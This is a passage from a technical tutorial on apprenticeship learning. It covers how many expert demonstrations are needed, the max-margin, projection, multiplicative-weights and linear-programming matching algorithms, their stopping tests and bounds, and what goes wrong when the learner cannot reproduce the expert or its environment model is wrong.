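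The remaining difference comes from the reward and the expert. The bound holds for every allowed reward, including one that depends only on the worst-estimated region. In the experiment, only about six of the 64 regions had any reward, so estimation errors in the others did not reduce performance. The expert was also optimal, so even a rough estimate could lead the algorithm to rewards whose best policy was nearly as good as the expert's.

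Results on more complex tasks also suggest that a few expert runs can be enough. In *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) used ten expert runs for each simulated robot. They also tried other numbers for a two-legged walker, and their algorithm did reasonably well with all of them.

A practical approach is to record a few dozen runs, measure how much each feature's total varies, and use that to calculate how many runs are needed. This works badly for rare events. If none of 50 recorded runs contains a collision, the measured variation and the estimated collision rate are both zero, but the expert could still crash in nearly 6% of runs. For a feature that may carry a large weight, the designer should keep the more cautious count.

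### One long recording

The counts above are for independent runs, each beginning from the usual starting states. Sometimes the designer has only one long recording. If the task resets naturally, as when a courier begins a new delivery, the designer can cut the recording at the resets and treat the pieces as separate runs. Without resets, it makes more sense to match each feature's average per step, because the recording contains only one example of a start.

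Consecutive steps are not independent, however. If a road is either busy or clear and switches with probability 1% at each step, the designer needs about 99 times as many consecutive steps as independent observations to estimate how often it is clear. A recording of 100 steps has a 37% chance of showing only one condition, and the designer couldn't tell from the recording that the other was missing.

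The relevant quantity is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the time after which the probability of any event is within 1/8 of its long-run value, whatever the starting state. For the road, the mixing time is 69 steps.

Zahavy and colleagues prove a bound for average rewards that needs 18/ε² × ln(2k/δ) independent observations of the expert's long-run behaviour. For k = 64 features, an error of ε = 0.1 per step and δ = 0.05, that is about 14,100 observations. Each observation is a single state instead of a whole run, but it has to come from the expert's long-run distribution, which is difficult to arrange when the mixing time is unknown. In a small two-state example, they ran the system for a guessed number of steps and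 recorded the final state. Guesses of 2 and 4 steps gave biased averages, even though the mixing time was 4. A guess of 30 removed most of the bias but wasted many steps.

The proposed solution, coupling from the past, simulates the expert from every possible state, starting further and further back in time, until all the simulations reach the same state by the present. That state is an exact sample from the long-run distribution. One observation takes on the order of |S| × (mixing time) steps, where |S| is the number of states. For a grid of 16,384 cells with a mixing time of 100, this is around 1.6 million steps. The expert also has to be available to act from any state, so the method can't be applied to one existing recording.

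Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that this may be tedious for the expert, and offer a second method that uses two runs in each round of learning. Both start from a state that the current learner would visit. The expert controls one run throughout, while in the other the learner chooses the first action and the expert then takes over. Each run's features are added up until the runs meet, and the difference between the two totals is an unbiased estimate of the gap between learner and expert.

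Having an expert available on request can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a learner that requests demonstrations from the states where they should be most informative. The expected number of requests is at most the learner's initial uncertainty divided by the least information it gains per request. For example, with 20 bits of uncertainty and at least half a bit gained per request, it would need at most 40 requests on average. The method requires a prior, which gives the learner's initial probabilities for the possible answers.

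### What the count does not depend on

Abbeel and Ng's count doesn't depend on the number of states, the number of actions, or the complexity of the expert's policy, because the derivation uses only the k totals from each run. A grid with a million cells on each side would need no more runs than the 128 by 128 grid, given the same 64 features and the same desired accuracy. Each run might need to be longer, because a larger grid usually calls for a γ closer to 1.

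Behaviour cloning, by contrast, has to learn what the expert does in each situation. Shani and colleagues illustrated this with a task that could start in any of 50 states and in which the expert always headed for the same final state. With few recordings, the clone acted at random from starting states it hadn't seen. The apprenticeship learner could infer from the recordings where the expert always ended up, and it learned to go there from every starting state. The difference almost disappeared once the recordings covered most starting states.

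*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* makes a similar comparison for tasks with a single decision. The number of demonstrations its learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. The paper shows that, when the demonstrations are optimal, a short list of possible rewards is a weaker assumption than a short list of possible expert policies. If the reward is simple, a few demonstrations can therefore be enough even when the expert's behaviour is complicated.

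Shani and colleagues attribute the independence from the number of states to two assumptions: the reward is linear in a small number of features, and the learner knows the dynamics. When they let the reward of every state and action vary freely between 0 and 1, their bound on the number of runs becomes proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. The number of runs also depends on the number of states if the learner has to work out the dynamics from the same recordings.

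## Running the matching algorithm and knowing when to stop

The designer now has an estimate of the expert's totals and needs a policy whose totals come close to them. The designer can't check every policy, because the 128 by 128 grid has 4¹⁶³⁸⁴ of them, even counting only those that fix one action for each cell. Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms, and Syed and Schapire's, instead build a short list of policies, one per round. In each round, the designer chooses candidate weights w, uses a planner (any reinforcement learning program) to find the best policy for the reward w·φ, and computes that policy's totals. The methods differ in how they choose w and when they stop. Below, μE stands for the target totals, exact or estimated.

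### The max-margin method

The max-margin method of Abbeel and Ng starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round it solves

t = max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, min over found policies j, of w·(μE − μⱼ)

The solution w is the reward under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin, and t is that margin. Finding w means solving a quadratic program, the same one that trains a support vector machine to separate one point, the expert, from a group of others. If t is at most ε, the method stops. Otherwise it uses the planner to find the best policy for w and adds it to the list.

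By the minimax theorem, t is also the Euclidean distance from μE to the nearest totals that a lottery over the list can produce. So if t is below ε, some lottery over the list is good enough. To find it, the designer solves one more quadratic program for the probabilities λⱼ that minimise ‖μE − Σ λⱼμⱼ‖₂. At most k + 1 policies need a positive probability. If t is above ε, no lottery over the current list is good enough, but a matching policy may still exist.

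Suppose the learner in the courier problem starts with "always C", whose totals are (2, 2). The distance to (6, 4) is 4.47 and the candidate weights are (0.89, 0.45), so the planner returns "always A". The best lottery over C and A has totals of (5.29, 1.18), at a distance of 2.91. The new weights, (0.24, 0.97), are larger for quiet, and the planner returns "always B". With all three roads now in the list, t is zero, and the final quadratic program gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

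Gammelli and colleagues still teach the 2004 approach in their 2026 textbook, but they state its goal as matching the expert from every starting state. Matching feature totals averaged over starting states doesn't guarantee this.

### The projection method

The projection method doesn't need a quadratic program in each round. It keeps a single lottery, with totals μ̄, and improves it as follows:

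1. Set w = μE − μ̄ and t = ‖w‖₂.
2. Stop if t is at most ε.
3. Find the best policy for the reward w·φ and compute its totals, μnew.
4. Move μ̄ to the point closest to μE on the line from μ̄ to μnew.

The size of the move in the last step is

λ = (μnew − μ̄)·(μE − μ̄) / ‖μnew − μ̄‖₂²

so the new lottery picks the new policy with probability λ and otherwise uses the old lottery.

Starting from road C, the weights are (6, 4) − (2, 2) = (4, 2). Road A earns 4 per step under them, B earns 2 and C earns 1.2, so the planner returns "always A". Then λ = (8 × 4 − 2 × 2)/(8² + 2²) = 28/68, or about 0.41, and the lottery's totals move to (5.29, 1.18). The next rounds go like this:

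| Round | Lottery's totals | Distance t | Candidate weights | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | 4.47 | (4, 2) | A |
| 2 | (5.29, 1.18) | 2.91 | (0.71, 2.82) | B |
| 3 | (4.24, 2.94) | 2.06 | (1.76, 1.06) | A |
| 4 | (5.21, 2.45) | 1.75 | (0.79, 1.55) | B |

By round 4, the lottery still gives road C a probability of 39%, although the planner found "always B" in round 2. From then on, the final quadratic program over the three policies would have matched the expert exactly. In the projection method, t is the distance to one lottery, which can be much larger than the distance to the best lottery over the same policies. So it makes sense to solve the final quadratic program every few rounds and stop when its distance is small enough.

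Designers who limit the weights by the 1-norm can stop even earlier, because they only need a lottery whose gap on every feature is at most ε. They can look for one with a small linear program over the list.

The projection method often performs better than it does in the courier example. Abbeel and Ng compared the two methods on their 128 by 128 grids with μE known exactly. Averaged over 40 runs, the distances fell at similar rates, with the projection method slightly ahead.

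### Why each round gets closer

The convergence proof uses a triangle whose corners are the current totals μ̄, the target μE and the new policy's totals μnew. The planner maximises the reward whose weights point from μ̄ to μE. It could choose the expert's own policy, so the new policy gets at least as much of this reward as the expert's. This means μnew lies at least as far in that direction as μE, so the angle at μE is at least 90 degrees.

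The line from μ̄ to μnew therefore passes closer to μE than μ̄ does. The worst case is an exact right angle. If d is the current distance and L is the distance from μE to μnew, the height of a right-angled triangle gives

new distance ≤ d × L/√(L² + d²)

With k features between 0 and 1, L is at most √k/(1−γ). The shrinking factor is always below 1, but it approaches 1 as d gets small. For 64 features and γ = 0.99, L can be as large as 800, and at a distance of 10 the guaranteed improvement is less than 0.01% per round.

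Rearranging the inequality shows how the improvements add up:

1/(new distance)² ≥ 1/d² + 1/L²

After n rounds the distance is therefore at most L/√n, so L²/ε² rounds are enough. Abbeel and Ng instead apply the slowest factor, the one at distance ε, to every round. This gives a valid but larger count, with an extra logarithm. (Their lemma on a single round also prints k in two places where the proof needs √k. Anyone who used it as printed would get about 3.6 million rounds for this example instead of 56,000.)

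If no policy can produce μE, the proof doesn't apply and t may never fall below ε.

### Multiplicative weights

Syed and Schapire call their method MWAL, for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning. It keeps a weight on each feature and starts with all weights equal. In each round the planner finds the best policy for the current weights, and then the method multiplies the weight of feature i by β to the power Gᵢ, where

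Gᵢ = ((1−γ)(μᵢ − μE,ᵢ) + 2)/4

β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T))

Here μ is the new policy's vector of totals and T is the planned number of rounds. Because β is below 1, the weights shrink most for features where the new policy is well ahead of the expert. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 then gives more weight in the next round to features where the policy fell behind. At the end, the designer picks one of the T policies at random with equal probability, so no final quadratic program is needed.

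For the 60/40 courier with non-negative weights, the method starts at (0.5, 0.5). Roads A and B tie, so suppose the planner picks A. Speed then has G = 0.6 and quiet has G = 0.4, which shifts the weights slightly towards quiet, and the planner picks B. The first five picks are A, B, A, B, A, after which the weights are equal again. The average feature expectations of those five policies are (6, 4), which match the expert's exactly, and the cycle then repeats.

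MWAL has no built-in test for when to stop. The designer sets the number of rounds, T, in advance using the theorem, which requires about 2,800 rounds to guarantee an error of at most 1 out of 10 in the courier problem. The designer can often stop sooner by computing two numbers. The first is the smallest advantage that the average of the policies so far has over the expert on any feature. The second is the advantage, under any one round's weights, of the best policy for those weights, which the planner has already found. The largest advantage that any policy can guarantee lies between these numbers, so once they are within ε of each other, more rounds can raise the guaranteed advantage by at most ε. In the courier problem, both numbers are zero after five rounds.

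This version assumes the signs are known. If they are not, we can add the negative of each feature and one feature that is always zero, which raises the number of features from k to 2k + 1.

### Bounds of thousands of rounds, and 30 in practice

Take 64 features, γ = 0.99 and an error of 10% of the largest possible total, so ε = 10. Abbeel and Ng's proof gives a count of

ln(√k/((1−γ)ε)) / ln(√(k + (1−γ)²ε²)/√k)

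which is about 56,000 rounds. MWAL's theorem requires

T ≥ 9 ln k/(2(ε′(1−γ))²)

where ε′ is ε/3 if there are no other errors. That gives about 16,800 rounds.

| Features | Error, share of maximum | 2004 bound | Adding up the improvements, L²/ε² | MWAL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10% | 56,000 | 6,400 | 16,800 |
| 64 | 5% | 260,000 | 25,600 | 67,400 |
| 640 | 10% | 708,000 | 64,000 | 26,200 |

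Abbeel and Ng reserve half of the 10% for errors in estimating μE, so a designer who follows them needs the 5% row for their bound.

Syed and Schapire present MWAL's smaller number of rounds as a major advantage, since its bound grows with ln k instead of k ln k. That advantage is real with hundreds of features. For 64 features, most of the difference comes from the looseness of the 2004 proof, and adding up the same triangle argument round by round gives fewer rounds than MWAL's theorem. The projection method also limits a different error, the Euclidean distance, while MWAL limits how far the learner can fall short of the best guaranteed advantage. MWAL's ε already includes the estimation error.

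Abbeel and Ng's gridworld had the same 64 features and γ as this calculation, and their plot covers only 30 rounds. The plotted distances are below 0.04 per step, or 4 in discounted totals, so the match was closer than the 10% used here. The 2004 bound guarantees a distance of 4 only after about 424,000 rounds.

Part of the gap comes from L. The value of 800 allows every feature to reach its maximum at once, but the grid's 64 totals always add up to 100, so any two policies' totals are at most 141 apart. With L = 141, the bound is 200 rounds for a distance of 10 and 1,250 for a distance of 4. The rest of the gap comes from the worst-case angle, because the bound assumes that every new policy is as unhelpful as the geometry permits, and the planner usually does better.

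The bounds show that the search ends in a reasonable number of rounds in any environment, but they predict running time poorly. A designer does better to monitor t and stop when it is small enough. The certificate t provides doesn't depend on how many rounds the search took.

### Why the projection method slows down

Zahavy and colleagues showed that the projection method is a case of the Frank-Wolfe method, a 1956 algorithm for minimising a smooth function over a convex set. Here the set is the achievable set, which contains the totals of every policy and lottery, and the function is half the squared distance to μE. In each round, the Frank-Wolfe method finds the corner of the set furthest in the downhill direction, which is what the planner does, and then moves part of the way towards it.

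Zahavy and colleagues point out that the name "projection method" is therefore a little misleading. Frank-Wolfe is useful precisely because it never has to project a point onto the whole achievable set, which can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies. Known results about Frank-Wolfe also apply here. The standard theorem removes the logarithm from the 2004 bound and gives 4k/((1−γ)ε)² rounds, or 25,600 for the example with 64 features. This is four times the count from adding up the improvements.

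Frank-Wolfe converges much faster if the target lies strictly inside the set. But if an expert is optimal for some reward, the expert's feature expectations lie on the boundary. For example, the 60/40 courier is optimal under equal weights, and the courier's totals, (6, 4), lie on the edge between "always A" at (10, 0) and "always B" at (0, 10).

Near that edge, the target lies almost straight ahead, but the method can only move towards a corner, and corners A and B lie far off to either side. It therefore zigzags, moving a little towards A, then a little towards B. It takes 45 planner calls to bring the courier's distance below 0.5 and about 1,150 to bring it below 0.1. Even then, the lottery picks road C, the poor starting policy, in 2.4% of runs, because the method can reduce that policy's share only by adding more of the others.

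Zahavy and colleagues considered moving the target slightly inwards, for example by mixing the expert's totals with those of a random policy. That could work if the designer knew μE exactly. But an estimated μE may already be inside the achievable set or some way outside it, so the designer doesn't know how far to move the target.

### Away steps

Their solution is a variant of Frank-Wolfe that can also take weight off a policy already in the lottery. Each round, the method compares two moves. One goes towards the planner's new policy, as before. The other, an "away step", goes directly away from the policy in the lottery that does worst under the current candidate reward. The method picks the direction with the steeper improvement and moves along it to the point closest to the target that keeps every probability nonnegative.

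In the courier problem, the first four steps are the same as before and bring the distance to 1.54. On the fifth step, the algorithm takes weight off road C because this is expected to reduce the distance more than adding road A would, and the distance drops to 0.32. Two more steps, one towards B and one away from C, bring it to 0.12 and then 0.04. The match after these seven steps is closer than it was after 1,150 steps without away steps.

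The guarantee also has a better form. The squared distance falls at least as fast as exp(−ρn) after n rounds, where

ρ = (1−γ)²C²/(8k)

so halving ε adds a fixed number of rounds instead of quadrupling the total. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. Methods in the MWAL family can't achieve this, according to Zahavy and colleagues, because their kind of analysis never gives a better rate than 1/ε².

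The constant C is the facial distance, the smallest distance between any face of the achievable set and any mixture of the corners not on that face. For the courier, it is the distance from corner C to the edge between A and B, about 4.24, which guarantees a match within 0.1 after 676 rounds. In a large problem, many policies have nearly the same totals, so the facial distance may be tiny, and nobody can compute it without examining all the corners. If the facial distance were 1 in the example with 64 features, the bound for ε = 10 would be about 45 million rounds, far worse than the ordinary Frank-Wolfe bound. The logarithmic rate is therefore useful for very close matches but gives little indication of how long a 10% match takes.

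Experiments give a better reason to use away steps. Zahavy and colleagues compared the two versions on a 5 by 5 grid and a driving simulator, with ten runs of each. They used an approximate planner and estimated the learner's totals from simulated runs. The version with away steps did clearly better in both environments, and its lead grew as both versions got more computing time.

They also point out an easy mistake in implementing the projection method. If the estimated μE lies outside the achievable set, the formula for λ can give a value above 1, which would require a negative probability in the "lottery". The program therefore has to limit λ to the range from 0 to 1. For designers who can only simulate the learner, they give a version that replaces its exact totals with averages over simulated runs. The number of simulated runs per round has to grow with the square of the round number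 to keep the same rate.

### One linear program instead of many rounds

Abbeel and Ng suggested in 2004 that a linear program over visit counts might replace their algorithm, though they expected exact solutions to be feasible only for small problems. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, worked this out. Their program has one variable x(s, a) for each state and action. These variables form an occupancy measure if none is negative and they satisfy, for every state s,

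Σ over a of x(s, a) = D(s) + γ × Σ over s′, a′ of x(s′, a′) × P(s | s′, a′)

where D(s) is the probability of starting in s. The equation says that visits to a state come either from runs that start there or from moves out of other visits. Subject to these constraints, the program maximises a number B that is no larger than the policy's advantage over the expert on any feature. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, a′) over all actions a′.

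The courier has one state, so the constraint reduces to x(A) + x(B) + x(C) = 10. The other two constraints are

B ≤ x(A) + 0.2x(C) − 6

B ≤ x(B) + 0.2x(C) − 4

The solution is x = (6, 4, 0) with B = 0, which gives a single policy that takes road A with probability 0.6 and road B with probability 0.4 at each step.

The optimal B replaces the stopping test. If the designer lists each feature together with its negative, −B is the largest gap on any single feature under the best possible match. A designer who can tolerate a gap of 0.1 accepts the policy if B is at least −0.1. If B is lower, no policy in this environment matches the target that closely. The other methods can't establish this just by running for a long time.

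Syed and colleagues timed how long their program and MWAL each took to reach 95% of the expert's value on grids like those used in 2004. The table compares their program with the fastest iterative version of MWAL they list for these grids.

| Grid | Features | MWAL, seconds | Linear program, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 35 | 9 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 1,402 | 11 |
| 128 × 128 | 64 | 308 | 80 |
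| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,470 | 589 |

The times were measured on a 2008 desktop computer, but the ratios are still informative. With 64 features, the linear program was about two to four times as fast as MWAL. With 2,304 features, it was over 100 times as fast, because MWAL has to compute every feature's total in every round. The researchers could stop at 95% because they knew the true reward. A designer running MWAL without knowing it would need a more cautious stopping rule.

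The linear program did worse than MWAL when the expert was far from optimal. In a driving simulator with known signs, Syed and colleagues used three experts, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the others, and scored the learners on 10,000 randomly chosen reward weights. With the expert that drove fast, the linear program's policy averaged 8.84, MWAL's 9.83 and the expert's 8.25. The order was the same for the other two experts. Several policies can have the same worst-case advantage, and the program can return any of them. This doesn't matter if the designer wants an exact match and one exists, since all policies with the expert's feature totals have the same value.

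The program also needs explicit transition probabilities and a variable for every state and action. For a robot with continuous joint angles, the designer would first have to divide the angles into a manageable number of states, so methods that need only a planner remain useful.

### What an imperfect planner does to the stopping test

The proofs above assume that the planner returns an optimal policy, but planners for large problems rarely do. The stopping test is still safe in the max-margin and projection methods, because t depends only on the totals of the policies that the planner actually returned. If those totals are accurate and t is at most ε, the lottery is within ε of the target, however bad the planner is. A bad planner can, however, keep t from falling. For example, one that kept returning "always C" would leave t at 4.47 forever.

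Errors in the totals are more serious. If the designer estimates each policy's totals from simulated runs and each feature's total may be off by 0.2, a lottery that appears to match the expert perfectly may miss by 0.2 on every feature. Before accepting a lottery, the designer should measure its totals again, using many more runs than for the earlier policies.

But a weak planner can stop progress. Suppose each policy it returns may earn up to e less than the best possible reward. In the projection method, the candidate weights have length d, the current distance. Under these weights, an optimal policy would earn at least d² more than the current lottery, so an imperfect policy is sure to earn more than the lottery only if d² is greater than e. The method can therefore get stuck at a distance of √e, which is 0.2 when e = 0.04.

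Designers can reduce this problem by rescaling the candidate weights to length 1 before planning, without changing which policy is best. The guaranteed improvement is then d − e, so the method can get stuck only once the distance has fallen to 0.04. Rescaling helps if the planner's error is a fixed amount, as when a program stops at a fixed tolerance, but makes no difference if the error is proportional to the rewards.

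MWAL's theorem accounts for these errors in the number of rounds. To get ε′, the planner's error and twice the error in each policy's totals are subtracted from ε, and the result is divided by 3. In the example with 64 features, a planner error of 1 raises the number of rounds from 16,800 to 20,800, and an evaluation error of 1 raises it to 26,300. These errors matter more for MWAL than for the other two methods because its designer relies on the theorem instead of a measured distance.

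### A quantum version and a method without a planner

*Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* analyses the 2004 method with an imperfect planner. Its bound on the number of rounds replaces ε² with ε² − e, so the bound becomes infinite at ε = √e, which is the same limit. The last step of the printed proof replaces a denominator with a larger number, which makes the count too small, so the exact bound needs checking.

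The paper's main contribution is a quantum algorithm that takes the same number of rounds but can do each one faster. The time per round grows with √k + S√A instead of k + SA, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For the 128 by 128 grid with 64 features, that halves this part of the time per round. But the quantum algorithm's time grows much faster than the classical algorithm's as the error ε or 1−γ gets smaller. Ignoring planner error, halving ε multiplies the classical bound by 256 and the quantum bound by about 34 million. With γ = 0.99, the quantum bound also has an extra factor of 10¹⁸. The speed-up is of theoretical interest for problems with enormous numbers of actions, but it doesn't help with the problems that designers solve today.

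Junca and Leiva's 2025 method is a more practical alternative that has a proved rate and needs no planner. Like the linear program, it works with occupancy measures, but it improves them through many small steps that each take little compute. In each step, it samples a few states and actions from the expert and from its current solution, and uses a simulator to find where they lead. It then adjusts the candidate cost (a reward with the sign reversed), the estimated value of each state and the learner's visit counts. The method, called stochastic mirror descent, returns the average over all steps.

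Without a prior guess at the cost, the number of steps grows as

SA × log(SA)/ε²

For the 128 by 128 grid and ε = 0.1 per step, this expression is about 73 million. Junca and Leiva leave out a constant that depends on γ and is large when γ is close to 1. Each step takes far less computation than a round of planning, so the two counts aren't comparable. A prior guess makes the bound much worse by adding a term that grows with S³A², though it helped the method recover the cost in their experiments.

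The certificate is also weaker than a measured t. The theorem limits the error averaged over the random samples, so a particular run can do worse. The averaged visit counts may not satisfy the flow equations exactly, so the policy the designer derives from them may have different totals. The designer can check this directly by simulating that policy and comparing its totals with μE, feature by feature.

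## Checking that the learner can reproduce the expert in its environment

The stopping test can succeed only if some policy available to the learner has totals close to μE. The designer also has to know what totals each policy produces, which takes either a correct model of the environment or a chance to try policies out. Both conditions hold in Abbeel and Ng's set-up, where the expert and learner act in the same MDP, the learner knows the transition probabilities, and the planner finds optimal policies. In other settings, the designer has to check that both conditions hold.

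### A star the learner can't collect

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes a video game in which the score is one of the features. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't learn to do. The candidate reward may then amount to the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". A learner trained on this rule may score very few points, even if it could score as highly as the human. Christiano attributes this failure to Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the learner can optimise any linear reward as well as the human can.

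Suppose the expert's totals are 8 for score and 5 for stars. The learner has two policies, one that ignores stars, with totals of (8, 0), and one that pursues them badly, with totals of (2, 1).

The projection method starts from (8, 0), so its first candidate weights are (0, 5) and the planner returns the star-chasing policy. The best lottery picks that policy with probability 5/37, or about 13.5%, which gives totals of (7.19, 0.14), 4.93 away from the expert's. The next candidate weights are (0.81, 4.86). Both policies earn 6.49 under these weights, so the planner can't find a better policy and the distance stays at 4.93 however long the method runs.

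The lottery lowers the average score by 0.81 points and gains about a seventh of a star. If only the score matters, the learner's first policy was already as good as the expert, and the search made the result worse. About one run in seven also scores only 2, which the average doesn't show. A designer who picks a single policy from the search could get a score of 2 on every run.

How much score the learner loses depends on the units and on how the designer measures the gap. If each star counts as three units or more, the closest lottery puts all its probability on chasing stars and scores 2. If the designer keeps the original units but minimises the largest single-feature gap, the lottery gives chasing stars a probability of 5/7 and scores 3.7. When the learner can't match the expert's totals exactly, the policy that comes closest may not be a sensible one.

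Knowing that score and stars are both good doesn't help the designer either, because Syed and Schapire's game value is still −4.29. The game value is never negative when, for any given weights, the learner can do at least as well as the expert, but this environment doesn't meet that condition.

### Telling a hopeless search from a slow one

A distance that has stopped falling may only be falling slowly, as in the projection method's zigzags. The planner's results can settle the question. For any weights w, the distance from μE to the totals of any policy or lottery is at least

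(w·μE − largest achievable w·μ) / ‖w‖₂

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a lottery at distance d from the expert earns at most ‖w‖₂ × d less than the expert under the weights w. With w = (0.81, 4.86), the expert earns 30.81 and the learner can earn at most 6.49. Dividing the difference by 4.93, the length of w, shows that every lottery is at least 4.93 from the expert. The current lottery is already at that distance, so a designer who needs a distance of 0.5 can stop searching.

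The calculation requires an optimal planner. If the planner's policy may earn up to e less than the best policy, the designer has to subtract e from the numerator. Without a limit on e, the result covers only the policies this planner can find. This matters in Christiano's game, where a stronger learning program might be able to collect the stars.

### Letting the expert adapt

Christiano proposes that the expert change the demonstration. The expert inspects the rule that separates expert from learner, then tries to achieve the goal without triggering it. If the rule is linear, the expert may be able to read the coefficients directly. In the example, the weight on stars is six times the weight on score, so collecting stars distinguishes the expert from the learner. If the expert stops collecting them and still scores 8, the new demonstration has totals of (8, 0), which the learner can match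 exactly.

This lets someone who knows what the task is for choose what to give up, instead of leaving the choice to the distance formula. If score and stars matter equally, with weights (0.5, 0.5), the original demonstration is worth 6.5 and the adapted one 4. The learner could never have earned more than 4, so the adaptation loses nothing the learner could have achieved. If stars matter nine times as much as score, the expert should demonstrate the clumsy chase instead, because it is worth 1.1 and the adapted demonstration only 0.8.

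Demonstrators should normally do the job as they usually would, but adapting to what the learner can do is an exception. An expert who adapts needs to know which behaviours the learner can carry out, and should demonstrate the best of them rather than something designed to teach.

Christiano expects most cases to be harder than this one. The human and the learner may take different kinds of paths through the game, and a person may struggle to play like a machine. He suggests letting the human direct the learner's character with instructions such as "move to point X", so that the demonstration includes only movements the learner can make. He notes that researchers already do something similar informally when they choose tasks that current systems can accomplish in ways those systems can imitate.

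### Different bodies and different information

Robots often can't move as people do. The survey *Learning from Observation* gives the example of a robot whose torque limits or friction differ from those of human muscles, so that no action takes it from one posture to the next as the person did. The survey describes a method by Cao and Sadigh that trains a model to identify the action behind each recorded movement, or to output "None" if the robot has no such action. The learner then uses only the demonstrations it can carry out. According to the survey, an accurate model can be difficult to learn.

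Dropping demonstrations also changes the average the robot is trained to match. If the designer drops the steep routes because the robot can't follow the expert on them, the remaining runs show only how the expert behaves on flat ones. The new average describes the expert's performance over a different set of starting states, and the guarantee applies to that set. The designer still has to decide what the robot should do when a run starts on a hill.

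An expert may also have information that the learner lacks. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) studies experts who act on variables that the recordings omit. For the driver who likes speed only on a clear road, suppose the designer has correctly listed "fast", "clear road" and their product, but the learner can't see whether the road is clear. The expert's totals for fast steps and for fast steps on a clear road are both 5. A learner that drives fast with probability p gets totals of 10p and 5p, so it can match either one but not both.

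The closest match has p = 0.6, with totals of 6 and 3. As with the stars, it isn't the best policy available. Under the true reward, which gives 1 for each fast step on a clear road, it earns 3 while the expert earns 5. Always driving fast would also have earned 5, because this reward doesn't penalise speed in traffic.

Shao recommends policies that use the history of a run, since past observations can contain information about what is hidden. If the road usually stays clear for a while, a learner that remembers the last few steps can guess the road's present state. Hidden variables can also create misleading patterns in the data. In Shao's example, airline ticket prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a program may wrongly learn that higher prices drive sales.

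### What a wrong model costs

Suppose the learner could match the expert but plans with an inaccurate model. For every state and action, let the model's probability of any event at the next step be wrong by at most α. Now run the same policy in the model and in the real environment from the same start. At each step, the two runs have a chance of at most α of separating, so by step t they have separated with probability at most 1 − (1−α)ᵗ. A feature between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1 after that, which gives

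|real total − model total| ≤ Σ γᵗ[1 − (1−α)ᵗ]

= γα / ((1−γ)(1−γ+γα))

| Discount factor γ | Model error per step α | Largest error, share of maximum total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 8.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 9.0% |

Some environments reach these limits. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step, and the model omits this. With γ = 0.99, a feature that equals 1 at every working step has a discounted total of 100 in the model but only about 50 in reality.

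Since μE comes from recordings of the real environment, the model error affects only the learner's feature expectations. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the learner can fall short of the expert by at most the largest gap between them on any single feature, as measured in the model, plus the error above. If the designer also used the model to calculate the expert's feature expectations, the error could count twice.

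A designer who can run the learner safely doesn't need this bound, because they can estimate the learner's totals from real runs in the same way as the expert's, and any gap will include the effects of the model error. A wrong model can also make an achievable target look impossible. If the model includes breakdowns that never happen, there may be no policy that reaches the expert's totals in the model, so if the search stalls, the designer has reason to check the model as well as the learner's abilities.

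### A cautious model built from the expert's runs

Syed and Schapire sketch a method for when the transition probabilities are unknown and the only data are recordings of the expert's runs. The designer uses the recordings to estimate the transition probabilities for every state-action pair that the expert visited often. In the resulting model, every other pair leads to a "dead state" that the learner can't leave. The designer then runs MWAL on this model.

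The expert rarely leaves the well-recorded part of the environment, so its policy has almost the same feature totals in the cautious model as in reality. The learner therefore still has a policy available that is nearly equal to the expert's. If the learner goes elsewhere, the model underestimates its reward, as long as the dead state has the lowest value of every listed feature, including any negated ones. If negated features were exempt, the dead state would be attractive because it has no collisions.

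With enough runs, this adds an error on the order of ε to their guarantee. Ignoring its unspecified constant, the main term in the required number of runs is

|S|³|A| / (8ε³) × ln(|S|³|A| / (δε))

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 5 million for ten states and three actions. For the 128 by 128 grid, it is about 8 × 10¹⁶. The result shows that expert data can be enough in principle, but the count that ignored the number of states no longer applies. The learner also has no way to discover a good route that the expert never used.

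### Moving to another environment

A match holds only for the environment where the designer established it, because feature expectations depend on the transition probabilities as well as the policy. The match doesn't restrict what the learner does in situations that never occur in that environment.

A learner matches the 60/40 expert courier's totals of (6, 4) by making the same choices at random. Both then move to a town where road C is closed and road A floods on half of all steps. A trip on a flooded road has features (0, 0). The expert takes road B when A floods and otherwise keeps to the old habits, for totals of (3, 7). The learner ignores the floods and gets (3, 4). With weights (0.2, 0.8), the expert earns 6.2 and the learner 3.8, although their values were identical in the old town.

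Repeating the search with the old target doesn't fix this. No policy can collect more than 5 for speed in the new town, so none can match (6, 4). The closest policy takes road A whenever it is dry. When A is flooded, it takes road B 80% of the time and the flooded road otherwise, because more trips on B would push quiet above the old target. Its totals are (5, 4), so with weights (0.2, 0.8) it earns 4.2, which is 2.0 less than the expert. The old totals described a good balance between speed and quiet in a town without floods. The designer needs new demonstrations or a reward that remains valid in the new town.

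Small changes are less serious. If the transition probabilities change by at most α at every step and both policies stay the same, each policy's totals can change by at most the amount in the model-error formula. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1%, two policies whose totals matched exactly before the change can differ by at most about 1.7 per feature afterward. This limit doesn't cover an expert who adapts, like the courier in the flooded town.

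### Learning the dynamics by trying things out

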